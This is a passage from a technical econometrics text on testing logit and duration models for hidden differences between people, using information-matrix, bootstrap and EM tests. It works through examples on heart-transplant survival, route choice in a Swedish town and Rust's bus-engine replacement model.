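When a sample has no upsets, the moment takes the same small negative value in all 100 comparisons. The regression then fits the column of ones perfectly, so n R² is 100, above the critical value of 3.84. The exact variance, which depends only on the 98% choice probability, gives a statistic of 2.0. Overall, the n R² shortcut rejects this correct model in 13% of samples, and the exact version rejects it in 5%.

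Nearly all of the shortcut's rejections come from samples with too few upsets, whereas differences between people produce too many. Each upset raises the estimated variance as well as the moment, so the shortcut rejects for too many upsets only when there are at least eight, while the exact version rejects at five or more. The noisy variance estimate therefore causes false alarms and reduces the test's power.

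The false-alarm problem grows with the number of information-matrix entries tested. A logit with five options, a constant and two features has 12 coefficients and 60 entries to test. The covariance matrix of these 72 quantities has 2,628 distinct elements, which the regression might have to estimate from a few hundred choices. Stomberg and White, in *Bootstrapping the Information Matrix Test*, found this curse of dimensionality in simulations with linear regressions and probit models.

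The added-variable test avoids the worst of this problem because an ordinary logit program computes variances from the fitted probabilities. The test's false alarm rate stayed near 5% in McFadden and Train's simulations. But the problem can also affect their regression for a fitted mixture.

Davidson and MacKinnon (1992), in *A New Form of the Information Matrix Test*, replaced the regression of ones with a regression that has two rows for each observation. They derived the test from an explicit alternative in which parameters vary at random, and it performed very well in simulations of linear regression. However, it requires a model that smoothly transforms each outcome into a standard normal error. A choice between two answers has only two possible outcomes, so no such transformation exists and the test can't be used for a logit.

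### Exact variances for the logit

For choice models, Amengual and colleagues found a simpler solution, which is to work out the covariance matrix on paper. The variance given earlier for two options is a special case. Let u_j be the residual for option j, so that it equals 1 − p_j if the person chose j and −p_j otherwise. The test uses products of these residuals minus their expected values:

m_jj = u_j² − p_j(1 − p_j) and m_jℓ = u_j u_ℓ + p_j p_ℓ.

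Multiplying each of these by every product of two features gives the entries of M. Because a person either chooses an option or doesn't, the products of residuals simplify to

m_jj = (1 − 2p_j)u_j and m_jℓ = −(p_ℓ u_j + p_j u_ℓ).

If the logit is correct, u_j has variance p_j(1 − p_j), and u_j and u_ℓ have covariance −p_j p_ℓ. For a given set of features, the covariances of the moments follow. In the table, j, k, ℓ and h are different options, and the formulas are the published ones, factorised.

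| Terms | Expected product |
|---|---|
| m_jj and itself | p_j(1 − p_j)(1 − 2p_j)² |
| m_jℓ and itself | p_j p_ℓ(p_j + p_ℓ − 4p_j p_ℓ) |
| m_jj and m_kk | −p_j p_k(1 − 2p_j)(1 − 2p_k) |
| m_jj and m_jℓ | −p_j p_ℓ(1 − 2p_j)² |
| m_jj and m_kℓ | 2p_j p_k p_ℓ(1 − 2p_j) |
| m_jℓ and m_kℓ | p_j p_k p_ℓ(1 − 4p_ℓ) |
| m_jℓ and m_kh | −4p_j p_k p_ℓ p_h |
| m_jj and u_j | p_j(1 − p_j)(1 − 2p_j) |
| m_jj and u_k | −p_j p_k(1 − 2p_j) |
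| m_jℓ and u_j | −p_j p_ℓ(1 − 2p_j) |
| m_jℓ and u_k | 2p_j p_k p_ℓ |

To use the formulas, the analyst inserts the fitted probabilities, multiplies by the matching products of features and averages over the sample. This gives R, the variance matrix of the moments, and U, their covariance with the score. With the information matrix I, the statistic is

n m̄′ [R − U I⁻¹ U′]⁻¹ m̄,

where m̄ is the average moment. The subtraction allows for the estimation of the coefficients. With K options and L features, including the constant, the statistic has K(K − 1)L(L + 1)/4 degrees of freedom. The observed choices enter the variance only through the fitted coefficients, so a sample without upsets can no longer make it collapse.

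These formulas are for models in which the features describe the person, such as age, and each option has its own coefficients. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2024), in *Supplemental Appendices for Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, show how to convert the test to models in which the features describe the options. If d_j is the difference in features between option j and the first option, then

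M = Σ_j Σ_ℓ m_jℓ d_j d_ℓ′,

with both sums over every option except the first. For two options this reduces to the moment for pairwise comparisons.

### The parametric bootstrap

Even with the exact variance, the statistic need not follow a chi-square distribution closely. In the example with 100 comparisons, the number of upsets has a skewed distribution, so the exact version rejects in 1.5% of samples at the 1% level. Horowitz (1994), in *Bootstrap-based critical values for the information matrix test*, proposed finding the critical value by simulation instead. For a logit the procedure is:

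1. Fit the logit to the data and compute the test statistic T.
2. Keep each person's options and their features as they are, and draw a new choice from each set with the fitted probabilities.
3. Fit the logit to the simulated choices and recompute the statistic, including its variance matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B simulated statistics.
5. Add 1 to the number of simulated statistics that are at least as large as T, and divide by B + 1 to get the p-value.

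With B = 99, the test rejects at the 5% level if at most four simulated statistics are at least as large as T. Refitting in step 3 matters because fitting a logit absorbs part of any misfit in both real and simulated data.

Horowitz found that using more than 99 simulations made little difference to the test's rejection rates, which are averages over many samples. In a single analysis, a p-value near 5% has a simulation error of about 2 percentage points with 99 simulations and 0.7 with 999, so 999 simulations are worth the extra computing time when the p-value is close to the significance cutoff.

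The simulated choices must come from the single logit, even if the analyst has also fitted a mixture. The null hypothesis sets the variance of tastes to zero, the lowest value it can have. Cavaliere, Nielsen and Rahbek (2016), in *On the Consistency of Bootstrap Testing for a Parameter on the Boundary*, explain that in classic cases of this kind, a bootstrap that simulates from the unrestricted estimates gives an inconsistent test.

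Simulated samples can also be used to estimate the covariance matrix, as *The Information Matrix Test with Bootstrap-Based Covariance Matrix Estimation* proposes. This is useful for models whose exact formulas are hard to derive. In small samples, the method performs about as well as the efficient score form, a version of the test that uses analytical expected values.

### How often the corrected test is wrong, and how often it is right

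Amengual and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples from a correct logit with three options, a constant and one normally distributed feature. The model has nine entries to test. The four versions of the test rejected this correct model at the 5% level in the following shares of samples.

| Choices | n R², chi-square | Exact variance, chi-square | n R², bootstrap | Exact variance, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
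| 125 | 96.0% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 80.3% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2,000 | 50.7% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The shortcut rejected half of all correct models even with 2,000 choices. With 500 choices, its false alarm rate rose from 80% with nine entries to 94% with 18 and 100% with 30 or 60. Tests on pairs of options, which have three entries and use only the people who chose one of the two, still rejected the correct model in 34% of samples.

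The exact variance removes most, but not all, of the problem. At the 1% level with 500 choices, the test still rejected 4.3% of correct models, and the bootstrap reduced this to 1.0%. The bootstrap does not entirely correct the shortcut in larger models. With five options, two features and 500 choices, the bootstrapped shortcut rejected in 9.0% of samples at the 5% level, compared with 5.1% for the exact version with the bootstrap. The exact version's rejection rate was notably low in one case, at 2.6% with five options, one feature and 125 choices. This makes the test conservative, which reduces its power but doesn't produce excess false alarms.

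The power results below are for the exact version with the bootstrap at the 5% level, and each case uses 2,500 samples. The nested logit results come from tests on pairs of options.

| True population | 125 choices | 500 choices | 2,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 18.2% | 26.4% | 58.8% |
| Normally distributed coefficients | 40.5% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Nested logit, options 1 and 2 | 18.9% | 86.9% | 100% |
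| Nested logit, options 1 and 3 | 15.2% | 44.6% | 97.4% |

In the split population, the slopes for the second and third options were −2 and 2 for one half and −6 and 4 for the other, so the two groups responded to the feature in the same direction but with different strength. The normal coefficients had a standard deviation of 3 around a mean of size 2, so about a quarter of people responded in the opposite direction to the average person. The normal coefficients also had a much larger variance than the slopes in the split population, so the difference in power doesn't show that normal variation is easier to detect than a split population.

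In the nested logit, people first choose between option 1 and the other two, and then between those two if necessary. Everyone has the same coefficients, yet the test on options 1 and 2 rejects in 87% of samples with 500 choices. The bootstrap can't prevent rejections like this because its simulated people all follow the fitted logit. It corrects errors caused by a finite sample, but a wrong model of how people choose still leads to a rejection, and more data make that more likely.

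The tests on pairs also show that hidden variation can be confined to some options. The results table labels the design with normal coefficients as variation in the second option's coefficient. In samples of 500 choices from this design, the test on options 1 and 2 rejected 96% of the time, and the test on options 1 and 3 rejected 5% of the time, no more than the rate of false alarms. When people differ only in how much they like the second option, those who choose one of the other two still follow a binary logit. An analyst who tests only selected pairs can therefore miss the variation.

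More options do not always increase power. With 125 choices among five options, and the evidence spread across 30 entries, power against normally distributed coefficients was only 3.4%. With so few choices, an analyst should test a small set of entries selected in advance. Amengual and colleagues nevertheless recommend routinely reporting the test for multinomial logits. *Information matrix tests for switching regressions*, by the same three economists, finds that exact variances also give reliable false-alarm rates in regressions whose coefficients switch between hidden regimes.

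### Fitting two types and comparing

An analyst can also fit a mixture of two types of people and see how much it improves the log-likelihood. The likelihood-ratio statistic does not have its standard distribution here, because the types' shares do not affect the likelihood if both types have the same coefficients. Similarly, the second type's coefficients do not affect it if everyone belongs to the first type.

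The analyst in effect tries every possible second type of person. For each candidate type, the analyst checks whether adding a few such people would raise the likelihood, and the statistic is close to the largest squared improvement over all candidates. A wider range of candidates makes a large value more likely to arise by chance, which is why the critical values of Gu and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test rise with the range.

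Kasahara, Matsuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Censored Duration Models*, study the problem in data on how long something lasts, such as unemployment or survival after an illness. They use the Weibull model, in which a parameter δ scales the risk that a spell ends, and ask whether δ differs between people. Jin Seo Cho and Halbert White had derived a likelihood-ratio test for this model in 2010. It needs a lower limit of more than half the common δ, because otherwise the ratio of the two likelihoods has infinite variance. This limit has no economic justification. The test also requires simulation to obtain critical values, and its theory doesn't cover censoring that depends on people's characteristics. (A spell is censored if observation stops before it ends.)

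Kasahara and colleagues avoid these difficulties with an EM test, an approach that Pengfei Li, Jiahua Chen and Paul Marriott introduced in 2009. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a method of fitting mixtures that alternates between estimating who belongs to which type and estimating the types. The test works as follows:

1. Fit the model with one type and record its log-likelihood.
2. Fix the share of the first type at a starting value, such as 5%, 10% or 50%, and find the two values of δ and the other parameters that maximise the log-likelihood plus a penalty on extreme shares.
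3. Optionally, take one or two EM steps. The expectation step computes the probability that each observation belongs to the first type, and the maximisation step uses these probabilities to update the share and the other parameters.
4. Compute twice the gain over the one-type model, after subtracting the penalty.
5. Repeat for each starting share and keep the largest value.

The penalty is 10 log(1 − |1 − 2π|), where π is the share of the first type. It is zero at 50%, −6.9 at 25% and −23 at 5%, and it falls without limit as the share approaches zero. This keeps the fit away from mixtures in which one type has almost no members and its δ is nearly arbitrary. The fit can then reach the null hypothesis only if the two types become alike.

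The large-sample distribution is then the same as in the one-sided test of a single variance, with a 5% critical value of 2.71. To prove this, Kasahara and colleagues rewrite the two values of δ as a weighted mean and a gap λ. Because the slope with respect to λ is zero under the null hypothesis, they use the second derivative instead, as in Gu's version of the score test. This second derivative equals π(1 − π)∇²f/f, which is the diagonal entry of White's matrix M times a constant. The variance of δ across people is π(1 − π)λ². When the types differ only slightly, fitting two types therefore uses the same evidence as the score test.

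### Results for durations

The simulations compare these tests in 5,000 samples per case. About half the spells are censored when the model is correct. The power columns assume that half of the people have δ = 0.74 and half have δ = 1.93. The last column uses, for each test, the critical value that gives exactly 5% false alarms in the simulated null model.

| Test at the 5% level | False alarms, n = 100 | False alarms, n = 500 | False alarms, n = 2,000 | Power, n = 500 | Power, n = 2,000 | Adjusted power, n = 500 |
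|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 7.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 78.0% | 33.2% |
| Likelihood ratio, narrow range | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 9.1% | 69.2% | 35.6% |
| Likelihood ratio, wide range | 1.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.0% | 68.3% | 30.2% |
| Information matrix | 12.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% | 17.4% | 58.4% | 10.7% |
| Score, second order | 13.0% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 58.5% | 10.7% |
| Score, third order | 29.7% | 21.0% | 16.2% | 24.6% | 56.9% | 3.3% |

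A type's δ can be between 7/9 and 2 times the common value in the narrow range, and between 5/9 and 4 times in the wide range. The score tests use Laguerre polynomials to describe departures from the model's distribution. The second-order score statistic is an increasing function of the information-matrix statistic, so the two tests have identical adjusted power.

The EM test is clearly the best choice among these procedures as analysts normally apply them. The likelihood-ratio test has similar adjusted power, but in practice it rejects too rarely. The adjustment requires knowing the true model, so analysts can't make it exactly with real data.

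The comparison is less informative about the best form of White's test. Kasahara and colleagues used the n R² form, which has a noisy variance estimate, and adjusting the critical value does not remove that noise. In the example with upsets, the noise made an excess of upsets harder to detect. The EM test also ignores evidence for a negative variance, while their version of White's test treats both signs alike. A one-sided version of White's test with a more accurate variance estimate could well have come closer to the EM test.

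No test was good at detecting a small minority. When 5% of people had a δ more than three times that of the other 95%, the EM test rejected in only 8.4% of samples with 5,000 observations. The likelihood-ratio test rejected in 8.2% to 10.7%, depending on the range, and the information-matrix test in 5.3%. The EM test's penalty on extreme shares isn't the main cause of its low rejection rate, because the likelihood-ratio test has no such penalty and hardly did better.

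### Heart-transplant patients

Kasahara and colleagues applied the tests to survival times of 103 patients in the Stanford Heart Transplant Program. For 28 patients, observation ended before death. The table gives p-values for five sets of patient characteristics. The simulated p-values come from a related null model with 100 observations. Its parameters were not estimated from the patient data, so these p-values are a sensitivity check, not a proper bootstrap.

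| Characteristics in the model | EM | Information matrix | EM, simulated | Information matrix, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | <0.001 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.126 |
| Age and its square | 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.193 |
| Age, year of acceptance | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Age and its square, year | <0.001 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Age and its square, year, earlier surgery | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

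With the usual p-values, the information-matrix test rejects homogeneity at the 5% level in four of the five models, but with simulated p-values it rejects in only one. The EM test rejects in all five with either kind of p-value. The likelihood-ratio test never rejects with the narrow range, but with the wide range it rejects in every model except the one with age and its square, where its p-value is 0.884 and the EM test's is 0.003.

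A rejection does not identify its cause. The models omit whether a patient received a transplant, because transplants happened after acceptance and the Weibull model used here cannot include characteristics that change over time. If transplants affect mortality, patients with the same recorded characteristics will have different survival distributions, and this alone could cause the rejection. The first two models also omit the year of acceptance, which predicts survival and determines how long a patient could be observed.

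### What applies to choice data

The likelihood-ratio statistic has a non-standard distribution for choices for the same reason as for durations, and small minorities can be just as hard to find. But a logit has no counterpart to the lower limit on δ. For given features, the ratio of two types' probabilities for the observed choice cannot exceed 1 divided by the fitted probability under the single logit, so the ratio's variance is finite however extreme the second type is.

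The EM test's simple 5% critical value of 2.71 doesn't carry over to most choice models. Kasahara and colleagues prove it for one varying parameter, but two types of annotator may differ in their taste for length, politeness and accuracy at once. Fitting the model then involves searching over the directions in which the types might differ as well as the size of the difference. This makes it easier to improve the fit by chance, so 2.71 is too low. Even for one coefficient, results from 500 durations don't show how many choices the approximation needs, because a choice between two answers carries much less information than a survival time measured in days. In the duration simulations with 100 observations and censoring that depended on people's characteristics, the correct 5% critical value was 4.08.

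One of the EM test's main advantages is also less important in choice models. When censoring depends on personal characteristics, a parametric bootstrap has to simulate when observation stops, which the duration model doesn't describe. In a survey where everyone answers a fixed set of questions, the fitted logit is enough to simulate a complete data set, so the bootstrap can provide critical values for an information-matrix, EM or likelihood-ratio test. Kasahara and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues came to recommend the bootstrap for their own likelihood-ratio test because the large-sample critical values were unlikely to control false alarms.

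Bootstrapping the score test takes much less computation, however. With 999 replications, it requires fitting 999 more single logits. Bootstrapping a likelihood-ratio test also requires fitting a mixture to every simulated sample, usually from several starting points because a mixture likelihood can have more than one peak. The mixture fit does estimate each type's coefficients and share, which the score test cannot do. It is sensible to run the score test first, with exact variances and a bootstrap, and then fit two types if it rejects or if the analyst has reason to expect large differences that the score test might miss.

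## Drivers' routes in a Swedish town

A driver crossing a town makes dozens of small choices, and each one changes which roads are available next. Even a small town has far too many complete routes to list each one as an option in a plain logit. The dynamic logit avoids this problem by modeling a route as a sequence of logit choices, in which the value of each option includes the expected value of what follows.

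### A trip as a chain of choices

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, introduced the version for routes, known as the recursive logit. A link is a stretch of road in one direction between two junctions. A driver on link k picks the next link a with the highest value of

v(a|k) + V(a) + ε(a).

Here v(a|k) is the utility of the link itself, a weighted sum of features such as its travel time and whether reaching it means turning left. V(a) is the expected utility of the rest of the trip, and ε(a) is an extreme value error with mean zero. The choice of the next link is therefore a logit in v + V, and the values obey

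V(k) = log Σ_a exp(v(a|k) + V(a)),

with V = 0 at the destination.

Suppose a driver can take road A straight to the destination, with utility −2, or road B to a junction, with utility −1. From the junction, two roads lead to the destination, each with utility −1. The value at the junction is log(2e⁻¹) = −0.31, which is higher than −1 because the driver will take whichever of the two roads turns out better that day. Road B is therefore worth −1.31 in total, and the driver chooses it two times out of three.

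In a real network the roads form loops, so V(a) can depend on V(k) as well as the reverse, and the analyst can't simply work backwards from the destination. Taking exponentials solves the problem. If z_k = exp(V(k)), and Q_ka = exp(v(a|k)) when link a follows link k and 0 otherwise, the values satisfy

z = Qz + b,

where b is 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. One system of linear equations per destination gives all the values. It has a sensible solution only if the link utilities are negative enough that driving in circles never pays.

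When the analyst multiplies the link probabilities along a route, the intermediate values cancel and leave

P(route) = exp(v(route) − V(start)),

where v(route) is the sum of the link utilities. The chain of choices is thus equivalent to a single logit over all possible routes, of which there are infinitely many because of the loops. In the example, each of the three routes has utility −2 and probability one third. This is also the model's main weakness. If the two routes through B share most of their length, drivers probably see them as nearly the same route, and the share taking A should be closer to a half.

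The idea of solving for the value of the future inside a logit model comes from John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines (Mai and Frejinger, 2016, *Dynamic Programming Approaches for Estimating and Applying Large-Scale Discrete Choice Models*).

### The same model as inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists arrived at the recursive logit independently. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a maximum-entropy version in 2008 and applied it to the routes of taxi drivers. It picks the probability distribution over routes with the most entropy, or spread, among those that match the average features of the observed routes. That distribution gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the formula above with "reward"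 in place of "utility".

Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) state in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* that the two models are equivalent and differ only in how they are estimated. Ziebart and colleagues approximated the values by repeated updating, while the transport researchers solve the linear system exactly. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), repeated updating is less efficient in large networks.

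In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) set out the conditions for the equivalence. Each choice must lead to a known next link, rewards must add up along the route without discounting, and the driver must be certain to reach the destination eventually. If the result of an action is partly random, the simple formula for a whole route does not apply. They also warn that the reward can mean different things in two methods that produce the same probabilities. For example, a road that the driver could not use may get a low learned reward, as if it were unattractive.

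The likelihoods are the same, so White's test applies unchanged to a linear reward learned from demonstrations by the maximum-entropy method under these conditions.

### White's test on whole trips

Mai, Frejinger and Bastin (2014), in *A Misspecification Test for Logit Based Route Choice Models*, apply the test with one trip as one observation. Let x_n be the features of trip n added up along its route, such as total travel time and number of left turns. The log-likelihood of the trip is

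x_n′β − V(start; β).

V(start) is the logarithm of a sum over all routes, so its first derivative is m_n, the average features of all routes between the same two points, weighted by their fitted probabilities. The score of the trip is x_n − m_n. The second derivative of V(start) is C_n, the variance matrix of the features under the fitted model, and the Hessian is −C_n. White's matrix for the trip is therefore

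M_n = (x_n − m_n)(x_n − m_n)′ − C_n.

Suppose the model predicts that trips between two points take 10 minutes on average, with a variance of 4. A trip of 13 minutes contributes 9 − 4 = 5 to the entry for travel time, and a trip of 11 minutes contributes 1 − 4 = −3. If some drivers always take the fastest road and others don't care about time, there will be more very short and very long trips than the model predicts, so the average contribution will be positive.

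The test groups link choices by trip, as the test for pairwise comparisons grouped choices by person. If a driver avoids left turns throughout a trip, the products of residuals from different links therefore provide evidence of that preference.

Nobody can list all the routes, so m_n and C_n have to come from the linear system. Differentiating z = Qz + b with respect to one coefficient gives

∂z/∂β = (I − Q)⁻¹ (∂Q/∂β) z,

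which is another linear system with the same matrix. Differentiating again gives the second derivatives in the same way. White's formula also requires third derivatives, because the analyst tests at an estimated β and needs to know how much the average of M_n would change if β were slightly different. Mai and colleagues get these by finite differences. They shift each coefficient a little, recompute the Hessian, and divide the change by the size of the shift.

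They also derive the test for a logit over a sample of routes. For each trip, they draw 50 routes at random from a recursive logit and treat the distinct ones, plus the observed route, as the options. Some routes are more likely than others to be drawn, so they correct each option's utility by adding the logarithm of the probability of drawing that set if the driver had chosen that route. With this correction, the logit formula gives the true probability of each route within the set. These probabilities add up to one, and differentiating their sum twice yields the information-matrix equality as before.

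### Four models, all rejected

The trips come from Borlänge, a town of about 47,000 people in central Sweden. Its road network has 3,077 nodes and 7,459 links. The sample has 1,832 trips recorded by GPS, with 1,420 different pairs of start and destination and more than 37,000 link choices. Mai and colleagues use four features: travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for every link. All four have negative coefficients, as expected.

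Two of the four models add a correction for overlapping routes. In the logit over sampled routes, the correction is path size, which is smaller when a route shares more of its length with other routes. In the recursive logit, it is link size, the share of drivers between a given origin and destination that a preliminary model predicts will use a link. Both corrections have t-statistics of about 17 in absolute value. Path size raises the log-likelihood by 159, and link size raises it by 258.

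Mai and colleagues also simulated 1,832 trips from a recursive logit with known coefficients, and another 1,832 from a version with link size. In the table, the number in brackets is the degrees of freedom. The diagonal test uses only the entries for the coefficients' variances, and the full test adds the covariances.

| Data | Model | Diagonal test | Full test | p-value, full test | Computing time |
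|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Recursive logit | 0.19 (3) | 0.28 (6) | 0.99 | 50 min |
| Simulated | Recursive logit with link size | 5.54 (4) | 17.7 (10) | 0.06 | 4 h 21 min |
| Simulated | Sampled routes | 0.14 (3) | 0.18 (6) | 0.99 | 20 s |
| Real | Recursive logit | 21.09 (4) | 89.16 (10) | < 0.001 | 1 h 30 min |
| Real | Recursive logit with link size | 69.17 (5) | 159.3 (15) | < 0.001 | 7 h 21 min |
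| Real | Sampled routes | 15.93 (4) | 63.89 (10) | < 0.001 | 30 s |
| Real | Sampled routes with path size | 42.63 (5) | 148.3 (15) | < 0.001 | 44 s |

The test rejects every model on the real data. Correcting for overlap makes the models fit much better, but the test rejects the corrected models just as firmly. Their test statistics are larger, but this doesn't mean they are worse models, since they have more entries to test.

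The small sample might have explained the simulated case with p = 0.06, so Mai and colleagues simulated ten times as many trips (18,320). The p-value rose to 0.41, and they conclude that sample size had some effect. Chance could also explain the first result, because a correct model gives a p-value of 0.06 or lower in about 6% of samples, and the larger sample was a new random draw.

The other simulated results are surprisingly low. A chi-square variable with 6 degrees of freedom is as low as 0.28 in only about one in 2,400 samples, so the chi-square approximation may be poor for this model. But an error in that direction would make the test reject too rarely, so it couldn't explain the rejections in the real data.

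A parametric bootstrap would give more reliable critical values, but it was hardly practical with these computing times. Repeating the test on 99 simulated samples, at an hour and a half each, would take six days on the single laptop core that Mai and colleagues used, plus the time to refit the model. With link size, it would take a month. A year later, *A Decomposition Method for Estimating Recursive Logit Based Route Choice Models* (Mai, Bastin and Frejinger, 2015) showed how to solve for all 466 destinations with one linear system, which cut the time to estimate the recursive logit from five hours to under four minutes. The method doesn't work with link size, which differs for every pair of start and destination.

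### Roads, features or drivers

Mai and colleagues stress that the test does not identify the source of the problem. They mention correlated routes and omitted variables as possibilities. Correlated routes may still be the cause even though link size and path size did not remove the rejection, since both are only rough corrections. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, later dealt with the correlation more directly by letting the noise scale differ between links. Omitted variables are just as plausible, since the model has only four features. It leaves out road surface, traffic lights and scenery, and it assumes that travel times never change.

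The paper on the decomposition method offers some evidence about tastes, because it fits mixed versions of the recursive logit to the same 1,832 trips. One version lets the coefficient on travel time vary from trip to trip. Another adds a random preference for each of five main-road sections, such as the northbound part of national road 70, so that routes sharing a section are correlated.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Prediction error on held-out trips |
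|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −6,303.9 | 3.39 |
| With varying travel-time coefficient | −6,229.7 | 3.36 |
| With link size | −6,045.6 | 3.34 |
| With random liking for main roads | −5,970.3 | 3.22 |
| With both kinds of random variation | −5,921.6 | 3.19 |

Including the main roads in the model improves the fit far more than letting sensitivity to time vary, although it adds five parameters instead of one. When the model includes both, the varying time coefficient still improves the fit significantly.

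However, these results do not show that drivers differ. The mixed models draw new tastes for every trip, even for trips by the same person. A driver who is in a hurry on Monday and relaxed on Sunday would produce the same variation as two drivers with different characters. The random variation in liking for road 70 could come from some drivers' lasting preference for it, or from roadworks that made everyone avoid it for a week. McFadden and Train had the same difficulty with the vehicle survey.

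The mixed models also took three to five days to estimate, compared with an hour and a half for White's test on the basic recursive logit.

### How many people drove

The recordings came without socio-economic information on the drivers. In an earlier paper, *Capturing Correlation in Route Choice Models using Subnetworks*, Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) explain that a traffic safety study had put GPS devices in nearly 200 vehicles, but data from only 24 were available for analysing routes. Their sample has 1,693 trips by those 24 vehicles. If the same vehicles made the 1,832 trips in the later sample, each made about 76 on average.

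The test treats these trips as 1,832 independent observations. If a driver's trips resemble one another, the usual formula understates the variance of the average moment. Suppose every vehicle made 76 trips and the contributions of any two trips by the same vehicle have a correlation of ρ. The true variance is then larger by a factor of 1 + 75ρ. With ρ = 0.05 the factor is 4.75, which reduces the statistic from 89.16 to 18.8, barely above the 5% critical value of 18.3. With ρ = 0.1 the statistic would be 10.5, well below the critical value. So a modest resemblance between each driver's trips could lead the test to reject the basic recursive logit even if the information-matrix equality held for single trips.

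Trips by the same driver can resemble each other even when the routes differ. Different routes from the same home usually begin on the same streets, and a driver who dislikes left turns will avoid them on the way to work and to the shops. Exact repetition can't be the main source of any such resemblance, because Frejinger and Bierlaire count 1,408 different routes among their 1,693 trips, so only 285 trips, or 17%, repeated a route already in the sample.

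### Grouping the trips by driver

Tran and colleagues distinguish between correlation from routes sharing links and correlation from one traveller making several trips. An analyst who knows which vehicle made each trip can test for the second kind with the repeated-choice score test, treating drivers as annotators and whole trips as single choices. This test adds evidence from the products of scores x − m from different trips by the same driver. For travel time, a positive average means that drivers who took longer than the model predicted on one trip tended to do so on others. A change of mood that lasts only one trip affects the trip-level matrices that Mai and colleagues tested, but not these products.

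The many trips per driver partly make up for the small number of drivers. The standard error of the travel-time coefficient in the basic recursive logit is 0.098. Given the information per trip that this implies, with 24 drivers and 76 trips each, a one-sided test for variation in this coefficient alone would have about 80% power against a standard deviation of 0.5 across drivers, a fifth of the mean coefficient. In the mixed model with a varying travel-time coefficient, the estimated standard deviation across trips was about 0.8. If that variation came entirely from lasting differences between drivers, the test would almost certainly detect it.

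With only 24 drivers, however, the analyst can't test all ten variances and covariances of the four coefficients at once, because the covariance matrix of the ten moments has 55 distinct elements, too many to estimate from so few drivers. The analyst would do better to choose one or two coefficients in advance and find the critical value by simulating trips from the fitted model, keeping each trip's vehicle, start and destination. Refitting the model to 99 simulated samples, at four minutes each, would take less than seven hours.

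A rejection by this test would be much closer to evidence about people, but it could still have other explanations, such as differences in noise between drivers. After trying various specifications, Frejinger and Bierlaire gave four of the drivers their own noise scales, and all four differed significantly from everyone else's. The significance is probably overstated because they searched for the drivers who stood out, but the result suggests that some drivers follow the modelled costs more closely than others. Comparing several features, as described for pairwise data, could help to separate this from differences in taste.

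Geography could also explain the correlation. Drivers were not randomly assigned to trips, and most of a driver's trips start or end near home. If the map gives the wrong speed for a street there, the same error affects dozens of that driver's trips and looks like an unusual taste. Comparing the products from one driver's trips with those from different drivers' trips on the same streets would help, as it does with annotators who answer the same questions, but 24 vehicles may not provide many such pairs. Two members of a household may also share a car, so treating each vehicle as one driver would usually weaken the correlation.

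Habit is harder to separate from taste, since a driver who repeats a route because it worked before will also have similar scores from trip to trip.

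## Bus engines and markets: separating lasting differences from the effects of past choices

Habit is one case of a wider problem. When one choice changes the situation in which a person makes the next, lasting differences between people and the effects of past choices can produce similar data. The problem is easiest to see in the original dynamic logit model, in which a bus company decides when to replace its engines.

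### Harold Zurcher's decision

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine and pay operating costs c(x), which rise with the mileage x since the last replacement, or pay a replacement cost RC and reset x to zero. The mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000, whereas he would have replaced every engine at the same mileage if only mileage mattered. Rust therefore added random costs that Zurcher knew about but that were missing from the records, such as those from a failed component or a full workshop.

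Let δ be the monthly discount factor and W(x) the expected value of everything that follows from mileage x. The values of the two options, apart from the random costs, are

v_keep(x) = −c(x) + δW(x) and v_replace = −RC − c(0) + δW(0).

With extreme value errors, the probability of replacement is σ(v_replace − v_keep(x)). W(x) is the average of log(exp(v_keep) + exp(v_replace)) over next month's possible mileages. Since v_keep and v_replace depend on W, it appears on both sides of the equation. Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals and solved for W again at every step of the search for the best parameters.

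### Groups with a label

Rust had monthly records for 162 buses and fitted the model to the 104 newest. These buses fell into four groups by make and year, and he tested whether the groups shared parameters. The table shows the estimates when operating costs are linear in mileage and the discount factor is 0.9999.

| | Groups 1–3 | Group 4 | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 11.73 | 10.08 | 9.76 |
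| Rise in operating cost with mileage | 4.83 | 2.29 | 2.63 |
| Log-likelihood, mileage and choices | −2,708.37 | −3,304.16 | −6,055.25 |
| Log-likelihood, choices only | −132.39 | −163.58 | −300.25 |

Fitting group 4 separately gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 85.5 with 4 degrees of freedom, so Rust rejects equal parameters. Zurcher replaced engines 57,600 miles earlier on average in the newer buses of groups 1 to 3 than in group 4, even though a new engine cost about 25% more for the newer buses. The estimates suggest he did so because their operating costs rose twice as fast.

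However, about 77 of that 85.5 comes from two of the four parameters, which describe how far the buses drive in a month rather than Zurcher's decisions. The choices alone give about 8.6 with 2 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.014. If operating costs can be cubic instead of linear, Rust's log-likelihoods give 5.1 with 4 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.27. The evidence that Zurcher treated the groups differently therefore depends on the shape of the cost function.

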